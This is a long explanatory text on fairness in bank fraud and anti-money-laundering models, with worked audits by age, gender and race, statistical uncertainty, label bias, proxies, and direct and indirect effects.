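All of this assumes that the groups' true base rates differ. In the earlier example of uneven reviews, the younger group looked twice as risky only because the bank had checked it twice as often. If the true base rates are equal, a model can in principle meet all the criteria, so a bank would be wrong to accept unequal error rates as mathematically unavoidable.

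### Does a real difference in risk justify different treatment?

If the base rates of 2% and 0.5% are accurate, then on one view the bank may treat the two age groups differently as long as its scores are right. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin with a known bias. A predictor that uses every coin's exact bias seems perfectly fair, yet its error rates can differ between the rooms if their mixes of coins differ. Hedden concludes that, of the usual statistical criteria, fairness requires only calibration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Benjamin Eva's related proposal that each group's average score should match its base rate.

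Calibration alone isn't enough, though. If 2% of younger customers and 0.5% of older customers commit fraud, a bank could give every customer their age group's rate as a score, and the scores would be perfectly calibrated by age. With a threshold of 1%, the bank would flag all 10,000 younger customers and none of the older ones. This doesn't refute Hedden, who claims only that calibration is necessary, but it shows how little calibration protects innocent young customers. Lily Hu adds that unless a score is perfectly accurate, calibrating it for one pair of groups will leave it miscalibrated for others. For example, a score that is right on average for younger customers may overstate students' risk.

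Accurately measured differences in risk don't always justify different treatment. The philosopher Frederick Schauer discusses airports, which scan everyone's bags even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. Most people regard that as fair. Banks similarly check every new customer's identity.

The opposing view is that people should not have to answer for their group's record. The Finnish tribunal and the House of Lords reasoned along these lines in the cases described earlier. David Grant makes a related argument that honest members of a disadvantaged group often have fewer of the features that would show they are a good risk, which he calls evidentiary unfairness. International students are an example in banking. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) points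 out that many have new accounts and foreign payments for innocent reasons, and that official guidance treats this combination as a warning sign.

Taken literally, the objection would rule out nearly all fraud detection. The shop assistant's nine transfers look suspicious only because similar transfers by other people turned out to be criminal. Benjamin Eidelson's version is easier to apply. He accepts generalisations about groups if the decision-maker also considers how a person's own choices set them apart from the group. This favours evidence about payments, which customers make themselves and can usually explain, over age and sex, which they can't change to avoid suspicion.

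Occupation is harder to classify because people partly choose their work, but few can change it to satisfy a bank, and sex influences who does which job. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann give the example of a hiring model that is not given an applicant's sex but favours people who studied mathematics, a subject society steers men towards. A fraud model that penalises care workers raises the same problem.

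Ignoring a predictive attribute can also cause harm. If a bank stops using age and misses ten more mules, this harms the people whose money passes through those accounts. The case for ignoring an attribute is therefore strongest when it adds little to detection. Gender probably adds little, since there is little evidence from real banks that it predicts fraud. Most people also keep the same gender for life, so an innocent man whom a model treats as riskier for being male cannot expect that disadvantage to end later.

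The argument for treating age as a special case is that nearly everyone who is old was once young. If a bank checks people in their twenties more often than people in their fifties, each person faces more checks when young and fewer later, so nobody need be worse off than anybody else over a whole life. Britain's wide legal exception for age in financial services fits this reasoning, as does its lack of a similar exception for sex.

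The argument needs two conditions that fraud models often fail to meet. One is that the pattern lasts, but banks retrain their models, and recruiters move from one age group to another. These models didn't exist when a woman who is 67 today was young, so if a model now penalises older applicants, she has had no earlier benefit to offset the penalty.

The other condition is that later advantages can make up for earlier harm. They may make up for an occasional delayed payment, but are much less likely to compensate a 20-year-old who can't get an account to receive wages, or who spends eight years on a bank's internal register. So the argument supports mild, temporary checks that vary by age reasonably well, but only weakly supports refusing or closing accounts.

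### Choosing by task

A common rule is to base the criterion on what happens to the people the model flags. *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) equalises true positive rates where a flag leads to help and false positive rates where it leads to punishment. Because a refused account counts as punishment, *FairGBM* equalises false positive rates between age groups. The same choice makes sense for mule models that lead to frozen accounts, since a freeze harms the suspect to protect other people.

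For payments that scammers trick customers into making, equal true positive rates, by value as well as by number, are the better starting point because the customer whose payment the bank delays is also the person it protects. The bank still needs a limit on false alarms in each group, and that limit should be stricter if the bank responds to an alarm by blocking the whole account than if it holds one payment for an hour.

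In transaction monitoring for money laundering, a flag usually starts an investigation, and the consequences after that vary. Google Cloud's *Evaluate model fairness*, guidance for banks that use its money-laundering risk scores, recommends equalised odds as one suitable measure. The bank chooses the groups, such as gender, race or age bands, and counts each customer once on a fixed date, treating those with scores above the threshold as flagged. It must also define what counts as a real case. Google's example is a customer the bank dropped for money-laundering reasons after an investigation.

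That definition is weak because if a bank drops migrant churches on thin evidence, each unjustified exit counts as a correct prediction, and the false positive rate for churches looks low. Google Cloud lists unjustified reports and exits among the possible causes of gaps between groups, and suggests reviewing past investigations and choosing some new ones at random. It also suggests replacing data that closely track a sensitive group with the underlying risk factor, such as using the number of cash-intensive businesses in an area instead of the postcode. It advises against deleting one group's customers from the data to even out the rates, because customers are linked in a network and the effects are hard to predict.

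The true positive rate, one of the two rates that equalised odds compares, is also very hard to measure. In the mule example, 80 young mules are hidden among the 9,400 younger customers whom the model doesn't flag. If the bank counts those 80 as innocent, the false positive rate falls only from 4.90% to 4.86%, but the true positive rate appears to be 100% instead of 60%. A bank without random reviews can therefore compare false positive rates fairly well, provided its analysts dismiss alerts correctly, but not true positive rates. Until it has such reviews, false positive rates and precision are more dependable measures for this task.

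Hedden's argument counts against choosing by task, because it implies that a bank shouldn't equalise error rates at all if doing so requires flagging older customers on weaker evidence. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with three colleagues, who argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. This supports choosing by task, but a bank still has to explain to an older customer why it investigated her at a lower level of risk than it would have required for someone younger.

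Another way to judge a model is to compare groups by their ratio of false positives to missed cases, which reflects how the bank trades one error against the other. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King treat a difference in this ratio as initial evidence that the decision-maker cares less about one group. In the mule example, the model with equal precision and equal true positive rates passes this test, with six false positives for every missed mule in both groups, even though its false positive rates are unequal. Under equalised odds, the ratio is about 4 to 1 for younger customers and 15 to 1 for older ones. Deborah Hellman treats such a difference as only a hint of unfairness, because the ratio also depends on the base rates. That seems right here, as most of the difference arises because there are fewer older mules to miss.

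A bank can also meet the chosen criterion without helping anyone. It can equalise false positive rates by flagging more innocent people in the group that had fewer false alarms, as in the example with separate thresholds. The bank can prevent this by limiting each group's rate rather than only the gap between the rates. Raghavan and Kim warn more generally that developers who train a model to pass a statistical test may never find out why the groups differ.

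*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) uses equal false positive rates as its fairness measure for account opening, but calls the measure "by no means perfect". In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher argues that researchers are wrong to treat any such criterion as necessary or sufficient for fairness, and that criteria are better used as evidence. On this view, a bank that finds a fourfold gap in false positive rates has a reason to investigate, but may still conclude that the gap is acceptable.

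Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, and proposes studying how automated decisions affect people's welfare. Error rates miss much of this effect. Kamalaruban and colleagues observe that wrongly blocking a payment for essential goods does more harm than blocking one for a luxury, though each counts as one false positive. A bank could partly address this by recording, for each group, how long innocent customers wait for their money, how many lose an account, and how much victims lose to fraud the model missed.

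## Measuring differences between groups

Once a bank has chosen a criterion, it can test its model on past cases with known outcomes. It sorts the cases by group, applies the threshold and compares the error rates. These steps are simple, but it is harder to tell a real difference from chance, and harder still to allow for undetected crimes.

### A worked audit

Few companies publish such tests on real cases, but *Detecting and mitigating bias according to the European AI Act* (van der Pol, 2026) reports an audit of a model that a Dutch telecom company uses to screen people who order a SIM-only subscription or a small loan for a handset. A bank would follow the same steps, although the telecom company's fraud label covers customers who couldn't pay as well as those who never meant to.

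An auditor starts by choosing the groups. Van der Pol divided customers at age 39.7 because that gave two groups of nearly equal size. Jesus and colleagues divided account applicants at age 50, as a compromise between a large enough older group and a clear difference in fraud.

Two broad age bands are easy to compare, but they can hide differences within each band. Suppose a tenth of a bank's innocent customers under 50 are aged 18 to 24, and the model flags 12% of them but only 3% of the rest. The whole under-50 group then has a false positive rate of 3.9%, almost the same as a rate of 4% for older customers. Bands of about ten years would reveal the problem, with extra boundaries where the law or known crime patterns suggest them (at 62 for American credit, say, or 21 for money mules). The auditor should settle the bands before seeing any results, because moving the boundaries afterwards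 can often make a gap appear or disappear.

The test should use the model's actual decision threshold and data with the real mix of honest and fraudulent cases. Researchers often remove most of the honest cases from the training data so that fraud makes up a larger share. This inflates the model's fraud scores, so a threshold that suits the training data may be far too low for real customers.

Van der Pol's test set contains 43,287 orders. The published rates imply these counts:

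| | Up to 39.7 years | Over 39.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 21,649 | 21,638 |
| Fraud cases | 728 | 378 |
| Fraud cases flagged | 54 | 29 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 121 | 16 |
| True positive rate | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| False positive rate | 0.58% | 0.08% |
| Precision | 31% | 64% |

The model caught a similar, very small share of the fraud in both groups, but its false positive rate was nearly eight times as high for younger customers. The relation between error rates and base rates in the previous section splits this ratio into two factors. Fraud was about twice as common among younger customers, which accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of four arises because the model raised 2.2 false alarms for each younger fraudster it caught and 0.55 for each older one.

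### Normalisation

The gap in false positive rates in the table is half a percentage point, which sounds negligible. Fraud models flag so few people that nearly every gap looks small on this scale. A common remedy is to divide by the larger of the two rates:

normalised gap = |rate of group A − rate of group B| / larger rate

If a model wrongly flags 0.2% of one group's honest payments and 0.3% of the other's, the gap is 0.1 percentage points, but the normalised gap is about 0.33 (0.1 divided by 0.3). With a million honest payments from each group, the model would delay 2,000 payments from one and 3,000 from the other. For the telecom model, the normalised gap between age groups is 0.87.

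Jesus and colleagues express the same information as a ratio. They divide the lower false positive rate by the higher one, so a normalised gap of 0.33 corresponds to a ratio of 0.67.

Multerer and colleagues rescaled their results for a similar reason when they tested how a payment's country affected three money-laundering models on synthetic data. Their simplest model apparently flagged about 0.25% of payments when they set the sending country to the United States. Switching to another country typically raised the share flagged by about half, or roughly 0.12 percentage points.

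The normalised gap depends on whether the auditor compares the rates at which customers are wrongly flagged or correctly cleared. The model that wrongly flags 0.2% of one group and 0.3% of the other has a normalised gap of a third, but it also clears 99.8% and 99.7%, and the normalised gap between those figures is 0.001. The auditor should normalise the rate at which the harm occurs. One or two cases can also produce a large normalised gap. Two false alarms among 1,000 customers in one group and three among 1,000 in the other also give a gap of a third. Auditors should report the raw counts, both rates and the normalised gap, and state which group fares worse, because the formula drops the sign.

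### An audit of card fraud models by gender

Normalisation changed the conclusion of a study by Kamalaruban and colleagues, who describe the study as the first published bias audit of payment fraud models. They compared women with men using two synthetic datasets, both of which record the cardholder's gender, age and location. Sparkov contains two years of card payments by 1,000 cardholders to 800 merchants, and IBMCard covers several decades of payments by 2,000 American cardholders.

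The researchers trained two versions of a LightGBM model, which uses boosted decision trees, on each dataset. Both versions used features that describe the cardholder's behaviour. One also used gender, while the other left it out, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. They trained each version ten times with different random settings and averaged the results. Following an earlier benchmark, they treated any gap above 0.05 as significant, though this threshold is a convention and not a statistical test.

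The researchers first set one threshold for everybody, at the point where the model raised five false alarms for every fraud it caught. At this threshold, it protected women and men about equally. The gaps in the share of fraud caught, by number and by value, stayed below 0.05 even after normalisation. The gaps in the two false-alarm measures, precision and false positive rate, looked insignificant at first but exceeded 0.05 after normalisation.

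In a second comparison, the researchers set a separate threshold for each gender so that both had the same number of false alarms per fraud caught. Differences in protection now appeared when they allowed few false alarms, as a bank with limited staff would. The differences shrank again at the strictest settings, perhaps because the model caught little fraud against anybody.

On IBMCard, the two comparisons gave different results even at the same setting of five false alarms per fraud. Detection rates were close under the common threshold but differed under separate ones. To see how this can happen, suppose that a common threshold catches 60% of fraud against each gender, with four false alarms per caught fraud for women and six for men. To get men down to five, the bank has to raise their threshold, and it then catches less of the fraud against them. A bank that uses a single threshold should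 start with the common-threshold comparison, because it describes what customers experience. The comparison under separate thresholds shows whether the model works less well for one gender.

Leaving gender out of the model did not reduce the gaps. Kamalaruban and colleagues think other inputs probably act as proxies for gender, but they did not identify which. Unequal fraud rates could also contribute on IBMCard, where the normalised gap in actual fraud between women and men was 0.10. They explain little on Sparkov, where that gap was only 0.02.

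The findings were consistent across both datasets, but both were simulated, and their designers decided how women and men spend and how fraudsters choose victims. The sizes of the gaps are therefore weak evidence about real cardholders. The warning about measurement applies better to real data because it follows from the rarity of fraud.

### How much of a gap is chance

An error rate from a limited number of cases is an estimate. For a rate p measured on n cases, the true rate lies, with roughly 95% confidence, within

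p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The n is different for each error rate. For a true positive rate, it is the number of known frauds in the group, and for a false positive rate, it is the number of innocent customers. Take a group with 40 known frauds and 20,000 innocent customers, where the model catches 24 of the frauds and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent:

- true positive rate: 60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or 60% ± 15 points
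- false positive rate: 2% ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 20,000), or 2% ± 0.2 points

The bank knows this group's false positive rate quite well, but the group's detection rate, estimated at 60%, could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. If the model catches 70% of 400 frauds in a second group, the difference between the groups is 10 points, give or take 16, so the model might even catch a smaller share of fraud in the second group. The bank would need about 370 known frauds in a group to measure a 60% detection rate to within 5 points. At a fraud rate of 1%, that requires about 37,000 customers.

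The formula is unreliable for very small numbers. If the model catches all ten known frauds in a group, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, but an exact calculation shows that the true detection rate could be as low as 69%.

Occupation is the hardest attribute to audit because it divides customers into many small groups. The Canadian data described earlier list 250 occupations for 195,789 customers, an average of 783 customers per occupation, of whom about 22 would be high-risk. A detection rate based on 22 people is uncertain by about 20 percentage points. The auditor can merge occupations into sectors or combine several months of data, but merging can hide an occupation that the model treats badly, just as broad age bands can hide how it treats teenagers.

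The telecom audit shows how a fixed threshold of 0.05 can mislead. The model caught 8.2% of the fraud by women and 7.1% of the fraud by men, a normalised gap of 0.13, which is above the threshold. Van der Pol applied Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if gender made no difference. That probability was 55%, so the gap is not evidence of unequal treatment. The model caught 4.6% of the fraud by customers in low-risk postcodes and 9.0% in high-risk postcodes, and the corresponding probability was 0.8%. For the difference in precision between age groups, 31% against 64%, it was 0.01%.

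Van der Pol ran 18 such tests, using two measures for each of nine attributes. Even if the model treated every group alike, about one test would be expected to fall below 5% by chance, but four did. A strict correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a threshold of about 0.3%, which only the age difference in precision meets. That correction is probably too strict here, because several of the attributes describe the same postcode, but the age result is clearly the most solid.

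At large banks, by contrast, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. If each group has a million innocent customers and the model wrongly flags 2.0% of one group and 2.1% of the other, the gap is far larger than chance would explain, yet few people would call it unfair. Reporting the gap with its range of uncertainty is therefore more useful than reporting only that it is "significant".

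### Counting customers and money

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but payments by the same person are not. A customer who regularly sends money to a sister abroad may set off the same false alarm every month. The Sparkov test set has 556,000 payments but only 924 cardholders, or about 600 payments each. For a comparison of women and men, the effective sample is much closer to 924 than to 556,000. Averaging ten training runs doesn't solve this, because the runs varied the model but used the same cardholders.

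Auditors usually use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in a gap between groups. They draw customers at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing, until the sample has as many customers as the test set. They then recalculate the gap using all of the sampled customers' payments. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the range of uncertainty.

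Error rates per payment can also hide differences in how often each person is affected. Suppose a model wrongly flags 0.5% of honest payments in every age group. If older customers make 20 payments a month and younger customers make 60, about 10% of older customers and 26% of younger customers have at least one false alarm each month, assuming the alarms are independent. Kamalaruban and colleagues recommend evaluating each cardholder's experience as well, for instance over the last 100 payments. They also point out that several people may share an account, so the gender on file may not be that of the person paying.

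The auditor should repeat the calculation by value, although the result will be much less certain. If a group has 39 frauds of €500 and one of €50,000, the large fraud makes up 72% of the money, so the group's detection rate by value changes by 72 percentage points depending on whether the model catches that one case.

### The Bank Account Fraud datasets

Most researchers cannot access banks' customer records, so they use public data. The Bank Account Fraud datasets, which Jesus and colleagues published in 2022, are among the most realistic because they are based on real online applications for accounts with a credit card. Jesus and colleagues chose 30 features, added random noise to protect applicants' privacy and grouped ages and incomes into bands. They then trained a generative model on this data and used it to produce six datasets, each with a million synthetic applications spread over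 eight months. The data include age, income and employment status, but not gender.

In the real data, about 20% of applicants were over 50, and about 2% of their applications were fraudulent, against 1% for everyone else. The base dataset keeps roughly these proportions. The other five each contain a deliberate distortion:

| Dataset | Older group's share | Fraud rate, younger | Fraud rate, older | Distortion |
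|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | None |
| Variant I | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Few older applicants |
| Variant II | 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | Large difference in fraud |
| Variant III | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Fraud easier to spot among younger applicants |
| Variant IV | 50% | 0.3%, later 1.5% | 1.7%, later 1.5% | Difference in fraud disappears after six months |
| Variant V | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | As III, but only for six months |

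Variant IV simulates a bank whose older records exaggerate one group's fraud, for example because of how the bank collected them. A model trained on the first six months and applied to the last two will have learned a difference between groups that no longer exists.

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 LightGBM models on each dataset without trying to make them fair, and set the threshold at an overall false positive rate of 5%. On the base dataset, the models that caught the most fraud had a false positive ratio of about 0.3, so honest applicants over 50 were more than three times as likely as younger ones to be refused. This is close to the 33% that *FairGBM* reported for real applications, and the later *FiFAR* study also found more false alarms for the older group.

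Results on the variants show that unequal fraud rates only partly explain the unfairness. Many models were fairer on Variant I, where the rates are equal. But on Variant II, where fraud is almost five times as common in the older group, the models were about as unfair as on the base data, which surprised the researchers. The best models on the base data were not always the best on the variants, especially the variants that change over time. A bank therefore can't assume that the best model in last year's tests is still the best once fraud patterns shift.

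The datasets are large enough to avoid the problem of small groups, with about 4,000 frauds in the base dataset's older group. However, the generated data don't fully match the real applications. At a 5% false positive rate, a model trained and tested on real applications caught 75% of the fraud, while one trained and tested on generated data caught about 55%. Most features have a slightly weaker link with fraud in the generated data, so the size of an age gap may differ too. The data also give ages only in bands, so nobody can use them to test the American cut-off at 62.

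### Audits of money-laundering models

Auditors of money-laundering models have less data. *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods* reports that no real bank data on money laundering are public. Publishing such data is risky because payments can reveal a customer's religion, politics or sexuality, and researchers have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data. Regulators have also turned to synthetic data. *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering*, by Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, describes a dataset that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority offered to firms in 2026 for testing new detection tools.

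*Explainable and fair anti money laundering models using a reproducible SHAP framework* (Mazumder, 2026) is the audit closest to this subject. Mazumder trained a random forest and a small neural network to recognise suspicious customer records, and chose thresholds that prioritised catching suspicious cases over avoiding false alarms. True positive rates differed between age groups and between regions, which served as proxies for other characteristics.

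This is weak evidence about real banks because the data are 10,000 synthetic records made with two software tools. Faker invents names, addresses and similar details, and the Synthetic Data Vault learns the patterns in a table and generates new rows that resemble it. If the original table is also invented, any link between age and laundering was put in by the designer or arose by chance.

The dataset is also small for this purpose. If 5% of the records are suspicious and the test uses a fifth of the dataset, the test would include 100 suspicious records, or 20 in each of five age bands. A 60% detection rate in one band would then have a margin of error of 21 points. Mazumder's audit is therefore more useful as a demonstration of the procedure than as evidence that money-laundering models disadvantage a particular age group.

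### What incomplete labels hide

All of these calculations compare the model's flags with a label, and the label can be wrong more often for one group than for another. As the earlier mule example showed, undetected criminals barely affect the false positive rate but can make the true positive rate look far too high. The effect on a comparison between groups depends on whether criminals are equally likely to be detected in each group.

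Suppose scammers trick 200 younger and 200 older customers into making payments, and the model stops 120 in each group. It misses 80 in each. Most older victims tell the bank, so 72 of their 80 cases become known, but many younger victims are too embarrassed and only 32 of theirs do. The bank then calculates:

- younger customers: 120 / (120 + 32) = 79%
- older customers: 120 / (120 + 72) = 63%

In this example, the model protects both groups equally, but the measured rates make it appear to protect younger people much better. If r is the share of missed cases that become known, the measured rate is TP / (TP + r × FN), where TP is the number of cases caught and FN is the number missed. The auditor can correct each group's rate using several plausible values of r and check whether the gap remains. The gap disappears if younger victims are assumed to be 44% as likely as older ones to report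 a missed scam. If 60% of younger victims and 90% of older ones are assumed to report, the corrected rates are 69% and 60%, so younger customers still appear better protected.

A bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused were honest, which makes a new model's false positive rate look too low, especially for groups that the old model treated more strictly. Suppose 10,000 honest older people apply for accounts and the old model refuses 1,000 of them. A new model would flag 900 of those same people, along with 100 of the 9,000 whom the bank accepted. Its false positive rate is 10% (1,000 / 10,000), but the bank has labels only for the people it accepted, so it measures 1.1% (100 / 9,000).

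Jesus and colleagues limited this problem by using data from a bank that had rejected very few applicants, mostly for legal reasons or because they didn't qualify for the card. The telecom data contain labels only for accepted customers and show signs of distortion. The fraud rate rises with the risk score of the customer's postcode up to a point and then falls. Van der Pol suspects that the company accepted people from the riskiest postcodes only if everything else about them looked good.

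### Estimating differences by race

Banks have customers' ages on file and often their gender, but rarely their race. American lenders generally may not ask about race, with exceptions such as mortgages. As a workaround, Kamalaruban and colleagues mention inferring race, ethnicity or national origin from a customer's surname and location.

The usual method of estimating a customer's race in the United States combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose that 30% of people with the customer's surname are Black and 70% are white, and that the customer's neighbourhood is home to 4 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. The relative weights are 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Black and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white, so the probability that the customer is Black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.7), or 63%. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is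 unrelated to where they live.

The auditor can then assign each customer to the likelier group, or count this customer as 0.63 of a Black person and 0.37 of a white person. The two methods can give different results. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 innocent customers, one 80% Black and the other 20% Black, with all other residents white. The model flags 6% of customers in the first and 3% in the second, regardless of race. The true false positive rates are 5.4% for Black customers and 3.6% for white customers. If the auditor can infer race only from location, assigning everyone to the likelier group gives 6% and 3%, which exaggerates the gap. Weighting by probability gives the true rates.

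Weighting fails when the model uses something that differs by race but that surname and address don't reveal, such as payments to relatives abroad. Suppose every customer has a 50% probability of being Black, based on surname and address, and the model wrongly flags 6% of the Black customers and 3% of the white ones. Weighting counts each person as half of each group, so it gives a rate of 4.5% for both and hides the difference.

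The method also depends on good statistics about names, which many countries lack. The Dutch auditors used a rougher version when they counted foreign-sounding names, and their count could not distinguish recent immigrants from people whose grandparents had immigrated. In the EU, inferred ethnic origin probably counts as special-category data, as recorded ethnic origin does, so the legal limits on testing for bias by ethnic origin would also apply to it.

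## Deciding whether to keep the attribute

Deleting age from a model may shrink a measured gap between age groups, leave it unchanged or even widen it, and detection may suffer a lot or hardly at all. The gap alone is therefore not enough for a bank to decide whether to keep age. The bank can measure both effects by retraining the model without age. It can then try to predict age from the remaining features to see how much information the deletion removed. A harder analysis separates the direct effect of age from its effect through customers' behaviour.

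### Retraining without it

The bank should train the second model, which excludes age, from scratch. Blanking out age in the existing model is not a fair test, because that model learned to weigh its other inputs with age present. The bank should tune both models with equal care and test them on the same months. It should also set their thresholds so that both raise the same number of false alarms. Otherwise, one model may look better at finding fraud only because it flags more cases.

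Take the earlier example of 100,000 customers, 1,000 of them fraudsters. Suppose retraining gives these results:

| | With age | Without age |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 670 | 655 |
| Innocent older customers flagged | 2,475 (10%) | 1,733 (7%) |
| Innocent younger customers flagged | 2,475 (3.3%) | 3,217 (4.3%) |

Without age, the model flags about 740 fewer innocent older customers and about 740 more innocent younger ones. It also misses 15 more frauds, but that could be chance. Both models score the same people, so the comparison depends only on the frauds that one model catches and the other misses. Suppose the model with age catches 40 frauds that the other misses, and the model without age catches 25 that the other misses. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then 15 ± 1.96 × √(40 + 25), or 15 ± 16. This includes zero, so the bank can't claim that age improves detection.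 With ten times as many cases in the same proportions, the interval would be 150 ± 50, and the bank could make that claim.

The labels can distort this comparison if the bank has checked one age group more than the other, as in the earlier example. A model that includes age will reproduce that pattern and score better for it when tested on the same records. Retraining therefore tends to overstate the value of an attribute that influenced past checks. Testing on customers chosen at random for review gives a fairer answer, even if the sample is small.

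### Why removal sometimes backfires

Whether removing the attribute narrows a gap between groups depends on why the groups differ. Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, showed this in their 2022 paper *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*. They added an invented attribute to real bank account applications, dividing applicants into groups A and B, so that they could control exactly how the groups differed. They generated the attribute ten times for each scenario and trained six kinds of model, with and without access to it.

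In one scenario, group A had two or four times group B's fraud rate, and the groups did not otherwise differ. Models that received the attribute flagged more of group A's honest applicants. Leaving out the attribute was enough to balance the error rates, because the models could infer almost nothing about group membership from the other features.

In another scenario, the groups had equal fraud rates, but two extra features predicted fraud only in group B. The models flagged a larger share of honest applicants in group A than in group B, and also missed a larger share of fraudsters. Removing the attribute widened the gap in false positive rates, probably because a model without it can't ignore the two features just for group A and so applies group B's pattern to everyone.

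In a realistic example from the paper, fraudsters tend to impersonate older people, who have larger credit lines, but register with fake email addresses. A suspicious address is therefore better evidence of fraud when the applicant claims to be older. A model without age would have to treat that address the same way for a 22-year-old, for whom it may be much weaker evidence.

The researchers also relabelled some of group A's honest applicants as fraudsters in the training data, until the group appeared twice as fraudulent as group B. The models then flagged more of group A's honest members in the test data, where the labels were still correct. A bank doesn't have correctly labelled test data like this unless it creates some by reviewing cases at random.

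These results show what can happen, but removing the attribute worked in the first scenario only because it had no proxies. Real attributes such as age and gender have many, which may be why leaving gender out did not narrow the gaps in the simulated card data described earlier.

### Predicting the attribute from the other features

A simple way to measure the strength of proxies is to train a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the features that would remain after removing it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports this classifier's AUC on held-out cases. The AUC would be 0.5 if the features carried no information about the attribute. The other features predicted whether someone was over 25 with an AUC of 0.79 in a set of German loan records, and gender with an AUC of 0.93 in American census records.

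Payment histories can also reveal customers' age and gender. Using real card transactions from the Russian bank Sberbank, the model in *LATTE* (Fadeev, Mollaev and colleagues, 2025) predicted gender with an AUC of 0.90 and placed 66.5% of customers in the right age group. The age data contain four groups of equal size, according to *User-Centric Modeling of Transactional Sequences with Explainable State Space Models* (2026), so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Simple totals and averages of customers' transactions, the kind of features fraud models routinely use, did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.877 for gender and an accuracy of 62.9% for age.

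A model may not need a long transaction history to infer a customer's gender or age. In *Open Banking Foundational Model*, Polleti, Santana and Fontes (2025) trained models on American and Canadian bank accounts to predict the holder's gender, age band and first name, typically from fewer than 20 transactions. They published only how the models compared with one another, so it isn't clear how often the predictions were right.

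A high AUC for predicting the protected attribute from other features doesn't prove that the fraud model uses that information. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) distinguishes proxy capacity, a feature's relationship with the protected attribute, from proxy use, how much the feature affects the model's predictions. Spending at certain shops may predict gender but have no influence on the fraud score. To check for proxy use, a bank can remove the strongest proxies one at a time, retrain the model, and see whether the gap between groups narrows.

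Proxies do the most damage when the labels are biased. Ceccon and colleagues trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000, without including gender as an input. They then relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners. The gap between the shares of male and female high earners that the model correctly identified grew from 8 to 21 percentage points. On another census dataset, where the features predicted race with an AUC of only 0.68, the same kind of relabelling left the gap at 5 points. Labels in money-laundering models mostly record suspicion, so if a bank's staff have been too suspicious of one group, a model with strong proxies can learn that suspicion without receiving the attribute.

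An overall measure can also miss a feature that identifies only part of a group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, simulated a feature for a population in which 20% belonged to the protected group. In one range of the feature's values, 91% did. An AUC-based measure of the whole feature was still only 0.52, barely better than chance. Sharma therefore looks for the most revealing value or range, and calls the feature a proxy if the group's share there reaches

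T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of all customers and B is how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. The bank chooses B, and Sharma uses 19 as an illustration. If under-25s make up 10% of customers, T is 1.9 / 2.8, or 68%. A student account whose holders are 90% under 25 would count as a proxy, even if most young customers have a different account. Rare values need care, because three young holders out of three prove very little.

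### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a model flags 6% of young customers and 3% of older ones. Part of the gap may arise because young customers make different payments, and part because the model assigns a higher risk to youth itself. To separate the two, an analyst makes a counterfactual estimate of the share of young customers the model would flag if they kept their age but behaved like older customers. In this example, that share is 4%.

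| Age given to the model | Behaviour given to the model | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Young | Young customers' | 6% |
| Young | Older customers' | 4% |
| Older | Older customers' | 3% |

Changing only the behaviour lowers the rate from 6% to 4%, so the indirect effect is two points. Changing only the age then lowers it from 4% to 3%, so the direct effect is one point. With F(a, m) for the share flagged at age a with the behaviour of age group m, the general definitions are:

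- indirect effect = F(young, young) − F(young, older)
- direct effect = F(young, older) − F(older, older)

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect of three points. The split between them can change if the analyst instead estimates how many older customers the model would flag if they behaved like young ones. Suppose that figure is 4.5%. The indirect effect is then 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 points and the direct effect is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 points. The two splits differ because this model treats the same unusual payments as more suspicious when a young person makes them. A bank should calculate both splits, and report both if they differ widely.

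Deleting age makes the direct effect zero, but the gap won't necessarily fall from three points to two. The retrained model may put more weight on proxies such as student accounts, which would increase the indirect effect. Measuring the new gap requires retraining the model without age.

A bank can calculate the direct effect in its own model more easily than the indirect effect, because it can change the age in a customer's record and run the model again. For the indirect effect, it must estimate how the same customers would behave if they were older. An analyst might base that estimate on the behaviour of older customers who are similar in ways that age doesn't determine.

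Unlike the toy case, real data can contain a third component, which *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calls the spurious effect. It comes from other factors that differ between the groups. Suppose a bank signed up most of its young customers in a city where mule recruiters are active. The model flags young customers more often partly because of the city, although being young did not cause them to live there. Comparing young and older customers within the same city avoids attributing the city's effect to age.

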